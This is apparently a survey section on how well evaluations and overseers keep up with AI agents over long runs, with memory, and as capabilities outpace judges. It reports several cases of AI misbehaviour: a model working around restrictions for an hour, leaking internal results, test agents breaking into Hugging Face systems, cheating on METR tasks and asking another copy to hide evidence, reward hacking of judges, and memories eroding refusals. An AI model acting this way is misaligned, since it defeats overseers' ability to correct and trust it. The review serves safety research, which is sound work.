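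That history must include what the agent used. With the Provider Adapter, Astra carries forward reasoning that ARC Prize can't see, so an outside overseer with the same access would see the moves but not the reasoning that connected them. With the Standard harness, Astra leaves visible notes in its own dense shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which an overseer could learn to read.

More computation also does little for an overseer that can't tell whether its judgement is improving. The HealthBench results may be an example, since models found good answers and then abandoned them. An overseer built from the same model as the agent may be just as bad at recognising the best answer, however long it thinks. A person reviewing medical advice might still recognise the good answer, but only by using knowledge the model lacks, which more computation wouldn't supply.

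## What long runs and memory do to an evaluation

An evaluation usually tests an agent for minutes or hours, near the start of its work. Users may then run the agent for days, or let it keep notes from one task to the next. What the agent learns can change both its behavior and its capabilities, so results that were accurate in the first hour may no longer describe it well by hour fifty.

### Rare actions and late ones

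A longer run gives an agent more chances to take an unwanted action. Suppose the chance is 0.1% in any given hour, whatever has happened before. A developer who runs 100 one-hour tests has about a 10% chance of seeing the action at least once. If customers then start 1,000 runs of fifty hours each, about 49 of those runs will include it.

Repeating a test can help catch rare actions, but not actions that occur only after the test would have ended. An agent that looks for a forbidden route only after the permitted ones have failed for two hours will never do so in a one-hour test, however many times the developer repeats it.

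OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. Earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it, in one case for an hour before it succeeded. In another case, each step could look acceptable, but together the steps led to something nobody would have approved. Controls that approve or block one action at a time are badly suited to catching such a sequence.

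OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new evaluations. It had also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so it trained this model to remember them better. A new monitor reads the whole run as it develops and can pause the session until the user reviews it.

To test these safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI published no catch rate, and the replay is weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle failures unlike the ones that prompted them.

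The episode somewhat supports the view that a short lag is tolerable. OpenAI's oversight fell behind the model, and the company caught up because few people were using the model and OpenAI could stop them. But the lag still did some harm. In one case the model published results it had instructions to share only inside the company. OpenAI withdrew them quickly, but outsiders had already seen and used them.

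Evaluations can themselves cause harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber-attack skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

### Raising the score without improving the work

During a long run, an agent often revises its work in response to feedback. If the feedback comes from an imperfect judge, the agent may learn what the judge rewards instead of how to do the task better. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking because it happens through the model's input, without changing its weights.

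Pan, He and colleagues studied reward hacking with college application essays in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024). One copy of a model scored an essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested improvements. Another copy rewrote the essay, and the two repeated this five times. The researchers started with 23 essays written by people and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to score the essays against the same rubric, with three people reading each essay.

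With GPT-3.5, the judge and the people gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge rated the rewritten essays much higher than the people did. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. People agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but after the first rewrite they saw no further improvement, or even a decline, in depth, detail and style. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but by less, and the human scores for its later essays were rising.

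Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. The judge had therefore become a worse overseer during the run, even though its weights and rubric had not changed. The inflation depended on the author and the judge seeing the same number of earlier rounds. When one saw more rounds than the other, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant.

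An overseer that shares the agent's history may also come to share its mistakes, which complicates Christiano's hope that an overseer can learn whatever the agent learns by seeing the same things. A developer could use two overseers, one that follows the run and knows how the agent reached its result, and a fresh one that sees only the result. If their ratings diverge, a person should probably investigate.

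Both models in the essay experiment are now old. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a different kind of misleading feedback. The researchers swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each of 184 programming problems, so that a correct program would fail both. After each attempt, the model saw one test it had failed and could revise its program, up to eight times. Separate hidden tests, all accurate, measured whether the program worked.

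All six models in the study got worse over the rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined steadily, although it improved steadily when the feedback was accurate. GPT-5 often broke a program after a wrong test and repaired it after a right one. Most models rarely wrote the wrong answer directly into the program. More often, they decided they had misread the problem and solved a different one, which a reviewer looking for obvious cheating could easily miss.

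"Reward hacking" may be too harsh a name for this, since a human programmer who trusted the tests might do the same. The experiment isn't a direct repeat of the essay study, because it didn't use human ratings. But it shows that feedback during a run can lead much more recent models to abandon work they had already got right.

Training can make a model more or less likely to follow misleading feedback. Chen and colleagues counted 229 cases in which Qwen3 8B, a small open model, revised a program to fit a wrong test. After ordinary training on programming problems, the count rose to 855. When they added misleading feedback to the training examples, the count fell to 85, but the model did slightly worse on a separate set of problems. A developer who retrains an agent therefore can't assume that the new version handles bad feedback as well as the old one did.

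The optimizer's curse that Turner described can inflate a judge's scores even without feedback. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that selecting the program a judge rated highest out of 16 inflated the judge's scores relative to unit tests, although the selection involved no training. A larger judge's scores were inflated less, but changing one word of the instructions made two other judges go from too strict to far too lenient.

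*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways a system can exploit an evaluator's mistakes: changes to its weights, selection among its outputs, and revisions to its lasting prompts. No ranking of their vulnerability holds in every case, because the result depends on where the evaluator's mistakes lie as well as how far the system's behaviour has moved. An agent that has barely changed can still exploit a mistake near its original behaviour.

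Checking the judge beforehand helps only if the check resembles the real work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers tuned a judge on 15 code directories until it agreed with people 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, it agreed with them 51.9% of the time. If an agent moves into unfamiliar work during a long run, its judge may also have to grade work unlike what it was checked on.

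### What harmless memories can do

Some agents keep a memory between tasks. After each task, the agent stores a summary of what it did and how well that worked. When a similar task comes up, its software adds the most relevant summaries to its input.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how an agent's memory affects its safety. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on a standard set of software problems for three rounds and recorded useful strategies. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code and successfully carried out 0.6%. With the strategies in its input, it refused 54.4% and carried out 20.6%. Evaluating the model without its memory would still have given a refusal rate of 99.4%.

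In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two possible explanations: that some of the stored strategies were themselves dangerous, or that any long input would have distracted the model. To test the first, they had agents build up memories only from harmless tasks, such as navigating ordinary websites. To test the second, they removed the memories and made the instructions longer by the same amount. The table shows the percentage of harmful web tasks on which each agent behaved unsafely.

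| Model | Before | With memory | Longer instructions, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The longer instructions made little difference, so the content of the memories must account for most of the change. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the memories describe how to get things done but never when to refuse. Giving the agent more memories at once made it less safe. Adding memories of refusing harmful requests made it safer, but it also refused more harmless requests.

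These experiments measure whether an agent will help with a harmful request, not whether it will mislead its overseer. Other tests by Shao and colleagues come closer to testing the latter. They gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fictional work histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each history, some convenient action had earned good ratings. For example, a customer-service agent might learn from its history that refunds please people and start offering refunds nobody requested.

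With the memories, the models chose an action that had been rated highly but worked against the user or the company in 71.8% of cases on average. They never did so without the memories. The researchers wrote the memories to contain a tempting shortcut, so the figure measures how easily a memory can mislead an agent, not how often this will happen in ordinary use.

### Tools and workflows

Agents can also change the software they work with. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task was harmless, and the agent could write and save a tool for it. In the second task, a careless tool could cause a security problem, for example by unpacking a file from an untrusted source. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, either because the saved tool was faulty or because the agent left out a check that the new situation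 required.

They also let an automated search improve the sequence of steps a group of agents followed to write code. After 20 rounds of changes, the share of harmful requests the system refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share it carried out rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The new sequence looked harmless, since it only generated three answers independently and then combined them. But the combining step favoured the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one. Testing the underlying model by itself would not have revealed this, because the model hadn't changed.

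### How quickly an agent drifts

The right interval between evaluations depends on whether an agent changes gradually or all at once. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example of gradual change. If each generation of an agent complies with its safety rules 1% less than the one before, compliance will have fallen by about 40% after 50 generations. A developer who investigates only when compliance drops by more than 5% from the previous generation will never investigate. Comparing each generation with the original would trigger an investigation at the sixth generation.

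Memory can also change an agent abruptly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B, and tested it on ten questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable up to round 50 but much less safe at round 60. The logs showed that between those two tests, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. When models instead retrained themselves on tasks they had generated, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps.

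Ten questions are too few to measure the drop precisely, and the experiment covered only one simulated service. Still, the result shows why a fixed evaluation schedule works poorly for an agent with memory. An evaluation at round 50 would have found nothing wrong, and the change depended on one customer's rating, not on how much time had passed. A developer could instead test the agent whenever it saves a lesson that changes how it treats a whole class of requests, if the developer can recognise such lessons.

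Zhao and colleagues tested their agents every 20 steps and found a different pattern. Unsafe behaviour rose sharply at the start and stayed high, and none of the agents returned to its original level. For these agents, the first evaluation after the memory was switched on would have mattered most.

Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision each time. This simple remedy raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

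Clearing the memory is more thorough. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), which tests agents with misleading memories, models behaved unsafely much less often without the memory. A reset, like the one in the debate safety case, returns the agent to the state the developer evaluated, but also erases the gains from earlier work that *EdgeBench* measured.

A developer could copy the agent with its memory and evaluate the copy instead of erasing the memory. This would test the agent people are using, but the developer would have to repeat the evaluation for each agent whose memory has become different.

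### One model with three time horizons

An agent's conduct during a test can also make its capability hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold.

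| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

A small example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator leaves those tasks out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The 30% figure may be too low, because the agent might have solved some of the five honestly if it had tried. The 80% figure includes work the agent didn't do. The 60% figure may be too high, because the agent may have cheated mainly on the hardest tasks. In METR's case, leaving out the tasks with cheating also left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

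According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour estimate is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The highest estimate is at least 24 times as long, a difference of more than a year of progress at the 89-day doubling time that METR reported in January. If a reviewer can reliably judge work that takes a person up to 24 hours, the agent is well within the reviewer's range on the 11.3-hour estimate but far outside it on the other two.

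METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. This is reasonable, but OpenAI supplied those scores itself, and the trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

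METR found the cheating reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had noticed the model's bad behaviour and shared reports of it. This suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR would be more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Some of the incidents already included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. A falling rate of detected cheating could therefore mean that agents cheat less or that the overseer misses more of it, and an outside tester who sees only the finished model can't easily tell which.

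### Whether short training runs limit the danger

Shah, who now leads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, gives a reason to be calmer about long runs. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that developers could easily train an agent to be deceptive by accident. But they won't train agents on tasks that last a year, and he suggested "a week or a month at most". (The episode summary published with Wiblin's interview gives the limit as a week for now. They recorded the conversation in December 2025, and it came out in June 2026.)

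Shah expects an agent trained this way to look for chances to score well by the end of the week or month. Taking power from people would be a useful step only towards a much longer-term goal. He accepts that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to longer ones, but doesn't expect that by default. He also expects many problems with oversight to appear early enough for researchers to work on them.

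If he is right, an agent at hour fifty is unlikely to be pursuing a plan that takes years. But an agent that takes every chance to score well within a week is the kind that would cheat on METR's tasks. MONA is meant to remove part of this incentive by rewarding each step separately. The limit may also have moved since he spoke. OpenAI says its long-running models may act on their own for days or even weeks, although it doesn't say how long their training tasks were.

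In the same interview, Shah separated an agent's capability from its tendency to misbehave. He thinks capability grows fairly smoothly with computing power and labour, so a huge unexpected jump between two models is unlikely. A model's behaviour can change much more because it depends on small details of the later stages of training, so he wants developers to test for harmful behaviour before every launch. Shao and Zhao's experiments suggest that even this may not be often enough for an agent with a memory, since its behaviour can change between launches while its weights stay the same.

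## How well an overseer judges an agent that has moved ahead

When an agent slightly overtakes its overseer, the overseer may still judge it almost as well as before, or the agent may be able to get anything approved. This matters to a developer whose next overseer update is weeks away. If the overseer's judgement worsens gradually, a small capability gap may be acceptable for a while, but if it fails all at once, even a brief lag is dangerous.

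### The odds at a given gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated oversight as a game that either the overseer or the agent wins. They had up to 14 language models play against one another in four such games, and rated each model separately as overseer and as agent.

The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is E_O and the agent's is E_A, the overseer's chance of winning is

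1 / (1 + 10^((E_A − E_O)/400))

| Overseer's deficit in rating | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

On the Elo scale, the overseer's chance of winning falls gradually as the agent moves ahead. This gradual decline is partly an assumption, because the Elo formula always gives a smooth curve. Oversight could still fail suddenly if a small rise in the agent's general capability produces a large rise in its game rating.

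Engels and colleagues modelled how each game rating depends on general capability, which they measured with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The curve has two plateaus with a straight slope between them. Below a general rating of g₁, an AI is too weak to play, and small improvements make no difference. Between g₁ and g₂, its game rating rises by α points for each point of general rating. Above g₂, it has mastered the game, and further capability adds nothing. If α is 3 for the agent, a gain of 100 general points raises its game rating by 300, and an overseer that was evenly matched with it now wins 15% of the time instead of 50%.

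The slopes varied a lot between the four games:

- **Debate.** A judge decides which of two debaters is right. The judges' ratings rose with general capability, while the debaters' stayed flat.
- **Mafia.** Players try to identify a hidden opponent. Both sides improved, but the overseers improved faster.
- **Backdoor Code.** The overseer checks a program for a hidden fault. The agents improved faster, although the overseers began with an advantage.
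- **Wargames.** The overseer tries to stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story. The overseers improved and the agents barely did.

In Backdoor Code, more capable models were more likely to produce a faulty program that still passed its ordinary tests, but when they did, the overseer missed the fault no more often than it did with less capable models. The steep slope for agents therefore doesn't show that more capable models hide faults better.

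### When smaller steps help

In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which, if approved, becomes the trusted model that checks the next. The amplification loop also builds each new overseer from the agent just approved. Every check has to succeed, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose both sides' game ratings rise one point for each point of general capability. With a total gap of G points, n equal steps, and an advantage of A points for an overseer facing an agent of equal general capability, the chance of success is

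1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400))ⁿ

The table applies this formula to three invented cases.

| Steps | Gap 400, no advantage | Gap 400, advantage 400 | Gap 1,600, advantage 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 25% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% | 68% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 37% | 78% |

An overseer with no advantage is more likely to lose than win each step, however small, so adding steps only adds chances to fail. When the overseer has a large advantage, smaller steps can turn a task that would almost certainly fail into one that usually succeeds. Even then, making the steps smaller eventually stops helping, and in the last case 16 steps would succeed only 75% of the time. The best step size approaches about 174 points when the game strongly favours the overseer.

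A shorter update interval therefore helps a developer only if the overseer can usually catch an agent as capable as itself. If it can't, the developer first needs a better method of oversight.

Engels and colleagues used their measured slopes to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general rating if each game used its best number of steps.

| Game | Estimated success |
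|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's figure looks much better than the others mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. The best number of steps depends on how much the overseer and the agent each gain from general capability. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the overseer gains more, so a wider gap requires more steps. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, but one step is better beyond that because the agents improve faster.

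These percentages are projections. The models in the experiments had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, a range of 274 points, so nobody observed a gap of 400. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue without leveling off. They also treat each step as independent, although an overseer that wrongly approves a model would then rely on that model to make the next check.

Engels and colleagues also consider a developer who repeats the whole procedure. If each repetition has a chance p of failing permanently, the chance that the developer is still in control falls to half after ln(0.5)/ln(1 − p) repetitions, which is between six and seven if p is 10% and 69 if p is 1%. Repeating the procedure twice as often will halve the time it takes to reach that point, unless the smaller gap at each repetition also makes failure less likely.

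### When the judge starts to defer

Other experiments also suggest that the decline is gradual. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested 16 judge-agent pairs from one model family. The judges became steadily less accurate at detecting deception as the agents became more capable, and asking the judges to reason first didn't reliably help. Accuracy stayed above 90% when the judges only extracted individual facts and a logic program worked out what followed from them. Dividing the work this way, like using the contracts proposed in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, reduces how far ahead of the agent an overseer needs to be.

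Average accuracy can hide how much judgement human overseers have lost. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions that they could discuss with a version of GPT-4. The model was right on 75% of the questions, and the participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Someone who accepted every answer would therefore score 75% without catching any mistakes.

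Showing people the model's arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Extra guidance from the model on how to check its claims gave no overall advantage either.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people assisted by a model had done better than either alone. They found that the people probably did well partly because they knew things the model didn't. This advantage shrinks as models improve, so a protocol that works today may stop working even if people follow it just as carefully. A developer would notice this sooner by measuring how often people catch the agent's mistakes than by measuring how often they are right.

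### Training a strong model on weaker labels

Even an overseer that makes many mistakes may be able to train a stronger agent. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They hoped that the large model already understood the task and would learn from the labels what it was meant to do, without copying the small model's errors.

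They measured success as the performance gap recovered:

(large model trained on weak labels − small model) / (large model trained on correct labels − small model)

If the small model scores 60% and the large model scores 90% with correct labels but 75% with the small model's labels, the large model has recovered half the gap. A recovery of zero means the large model did no better than its supervisor.

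| Task | Gap recovered | Effect of intermediate models |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Small improvement |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% across small gaps | Clear improvement, especially for the largest students |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | No improvement |

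In each run for the last column, the small model trained a slightly larger one, which trained a larger one, which trained the largest. This worked in chess because the large models had learned well from slightly smaller ones and badly from much smaller ones. On the other tasks, a wider gap in size had not reduced the share they recovered, so intermediate steps had less to fix.

Reward modelling is closest to what an overseer does, because the model predicts which of two answers people will prefer. On this task, weak labels worked worst and smaller steps didn't help.

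On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues improved the results by also rewarding the large model for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. But the method lets the agent overrule its overseer, so it is much less attractive if the agent's own view needs correcting.

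The length of training also mattered. When the gap was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse before it had seen all its training data once, because it started learning the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues could identify the best moment to stop only because they had the correct answers. Stopping then would have let the student recover about 15 percentage points more on the language tasks and about 5 more on reward modelling.

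Later theory supports this warning. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed a simplified case with plenty of data and found that the student corrects its teacher's errors early in training but can get worse if training continues. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes that the student shouldn't train too long on weak labels, and that the weak model needs to be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence should match how often it is right.

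Other researchers have tried to get more out of a weak supervisor's labels. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) notes that noise in these labels can stop a strong model from generalizing reliably, and reports a method for producing better training examples that outperformed the usual approach on every model it tested. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) decides when to use weak labels by estimating whether the strong model already knows the answer. These estimates carried over somewhat to new kinds of questions. Both papers strengthen the case that a weak supervisor can be useful, but neither removes the need for some reliable source of information about the task.

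Burns and colleagues note that their experiment may be easier than supervising a superhuman agent in two ways. Their large models had already read a great deal of human-level work, which made the relevant knowledge easy for weak labels to draw out. Future models will also be very good at predicting what people would say, so they could copy human errors more easily than the large models copied a small model's errors.

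### An overseer that stays the same during training

In the weak-to-strong experiments, the student learned from a fixed set of labels. During reinforcement learning, the agent keeps producing new answers and the overseer keeps scoring them, so the agent can seek out the overseer's mistakes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how well a fixed reward model judges an agent that keeps training against it. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller reward model learned from the gold model's preferences, and the agent then trained to maximize the smaller model's score. Both scores rose at first, but the gold score later fell while the smaller model's score kept rising.

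For reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is how far the agent has moved from its starting version. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two models' outputs differ. The α term sets how much the agent gains at first, and β sets how quickly over-optimization reduces that gain. When the researchers instead picked the best-scoring of n answers without training the agent, the formula was d(α − βd).

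In these runs, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The formula therefore also describes how the gold score changes as the agent trains longer without an update to the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 1/3, the gold score peaks when d is about 7 and is back near zero when d is 20. The reward model's judgement fails gradually, but the agent can lose everything it gained if training continues.

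*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train an agent on preferences without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues compared agents with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one wasn't quicker to exploit the reward model. Both agents' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance. But the study tested only two sizes, and neither agent could deliberately manipulate its evaluator. The researchers warn that their formulas may not hold for agents that can.

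The gap in capability may matter less than the overseer's own weaknesses. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using approval from a fixed judge as the reward. The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer. In both comparisons Wang chose in advance, the agent further below its judge in capability fooled it sooner, in one case 3.5 times sooner.

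Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be fooled less by the end. In one pairing of judge and agent, the judge's approval rate rose from 57% to 91% over 150 training steps while the agent's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With the most accurate judge, the approval rate for the same agent rose only from 47% to 58%, and the agent's accuracy was still 33% at the end.

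Wang had only 12 pairings and couldn't statistically separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the judge's accuracy. In 11 of them the judge was at least as large as the agent, so the results provide little evidence about overseers that have fallen far behind. They do show that being more capable isn't enough to protect an overseer that never changes, because the agent can find its blind spots by trial and error.

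*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied an agent that began training slightly less skilled at the task than its judge and quickly overtook it, while the judge stayed fixed. The paper measures reward hacking as a decline in how well the judge's verdicts match the truth, and reports that training the agent through debate reduces this decline. Changing the form of oversight can therefore limit reward hacking without updating the judge.

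### Refreshing the reward model

Developers can also collect new judgements during training and use them to update the reward model. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The table uses the same invented values as before, with α at 1 and β at 1/3.

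| Distance | One round | Two rounds | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 9.3 |

Refreshing helps more the further the agent moves, but each additional refresh adds less than the one before. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues derived it from their single-round results but did not test it, and they expected it to fail for very short rounds.

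Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran the experiment over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, the current agent answered a set of prompts, a gold model picked the better answer in each pair, a new reward model learned from those choices, and the agent trained for 6,000 steps. The reward models came closer to the gold model with each round, with most of the improvement in the first three. When the agent trained with only the first reward model, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. Training a new reward model each round kept the score positive, but some over-optimization remained.

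The best results came from keeping all the earlier comparisons and restarting the agent from its original version each time. When the agent instead continued from its latest version, it over-optimized again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Mixing the latest version with an earlier one helped on average but didn't fix the worst cases.

These failures give some reason to doubt that a short lag is tolerable. A better overseer may recognise what the agent has been doing wrong but be unable to train it to stop. Reverting to an earlier version of the agent, as in Hubinger's inspection timetable, would be safer, but the agent would lose any useful skills it had gained since then.

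Wolf and colleagues kept every round the same length, so their results don't show which interval is best. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested more frequent updates without collecting new preferences. It gives extra weight to the old comparisons that best resemble what the agent now produces, then retrains the reward model. In theory, the reward model should be retrained after every change to the agent, but retraining it only after every k changes still clearly improved on standard methods.

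Collecting many more comparisons before training starts is a poor substitute for refreshing. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly with

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. The limit should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million roughly doubles log M, which lets the agent move about twice as far in KL divergence and improves the result by about 41%. The theory assumes that the developer chooses the comparisons without knowing anything about which answers are good. New comparisons drawn from the current agent's answers can concentrate on the places where it is finding mistakes.

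The new judgements also have to come from a source the agent hasn't already learned to fool. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) trained image generators against a fixed verifier. The verifier's agreement with an outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers then tried updating the verifier every 2,000 steps, using labels it had produced itself. Agreement recovered briefly after each update, but the peak fell from 0.50 after the first update to 0.19 after the fourth, so regular updates didn't keep the verifier accurate.

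### Agents that improve during the evaluation

None of these experiments measures how well an overseer judges an agent that becomes more capable within a single task. Engels and colleagues told models with fixed capabilities to play the agent's part. Burns and colleagues used labels from a fixed supervisor. Gao, Wolf and their colleagues changed the agent, but they did so through training, and the agent answered each prompt without building on earlier work.

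A fixed gap may not reliably predict what happens when an agent has more time. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) notes that if an agent makes independent attempts at a task, its performance rises by exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computation. If two equally capable agents compete for the best result, and one makes ten attempts while the other makes one, the best of the eleven attempts is ten times as likely to come from the first agent. Odds of ten to one correspond to a difference of 400 Elo points.

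An agent that can recognise its best attempt could therefore move 400 points ahead of an equal without any change to its weights. These points measure performance on a task, so they can't simply be added to the ratings from the oversight games. The gain might be larger if the agent learns from its earlier attempts, and would be smaller if it repeats the same mistake.

Researchers could test the effect on oversight by keeping both models' weights fixed and asking the overseer to judge the agent's work after one hour, ten hours and fifty hours. They would need to plant known faults or check the work independently to measure how many mistakes the overseer missed at each point. Running the test with and without giving the overseer the agent's full history would show how much of the gap an overseer can close by learning what the agent learned.

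## Whether evaluation schedules keep up, and what happens when they do not

A developer can retest an agent after a set amount of further training, after a set time, before each release, or when something suggests the agent has gained a new ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that nine of the twelve companies with published safety policies address how often they evaluate their models.

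Three leading developers now evaluate models mainly when they release one or judge that one has changed. Anthropic once had firmer numerical rules for when to evaluate, and its reasons for dropping them show why a strict schedule is hard to keep.

### A schedule with numbers in it

In 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It set a three-month interval between full rounds of tests. It also called for a buffer, so that a model that passed would still be short of a dangerous capability even if Anthropic scaled it up sixfold.

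Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, lists the changes since then. In October 2024, Anthropic switched to testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from later training. Effective compute counts gains in algorithmic efficiency as well as added computation, so tripling both is a ninefold increase. Anthropic also stopped specifying the size of the buffer.

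A fourfold trigger and a sixfold buffer would work well together, because a model that had barely passed one test would still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold at the next. This is the inequality from the start of this reference, with the distance to a dangerous threshold replacing the overseer's lead.

A calendar-based schedule is less reliable because progress over six months can vary. The table uses Anthropic's illustration of a normal year of progress (9×) and a year at double the pace (81×).

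| Growth in effective compute | Time to grow fourfold | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 9× a year | 7.6 months | 3× |
| 81× a year | 3.8 months | 9× |

At the faster pace, a compute trigger would move the next test almost four months earlier. A six-month calendar would not change the test date, and the sixfold buffer would run out after about five months. But a compute trigger alone would miss gains from a better scaffold or a longer run, because these need no extra training.

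Anthropic explained the longer interval in a review of its first year under the policy. Its latest tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline, and it thought the extra days had made them better. The short interval had pushed teams to run frequent tests when they could have been improving their methods. In one domain, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer because Anthropic couldn't confidently predict it with its techniques. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

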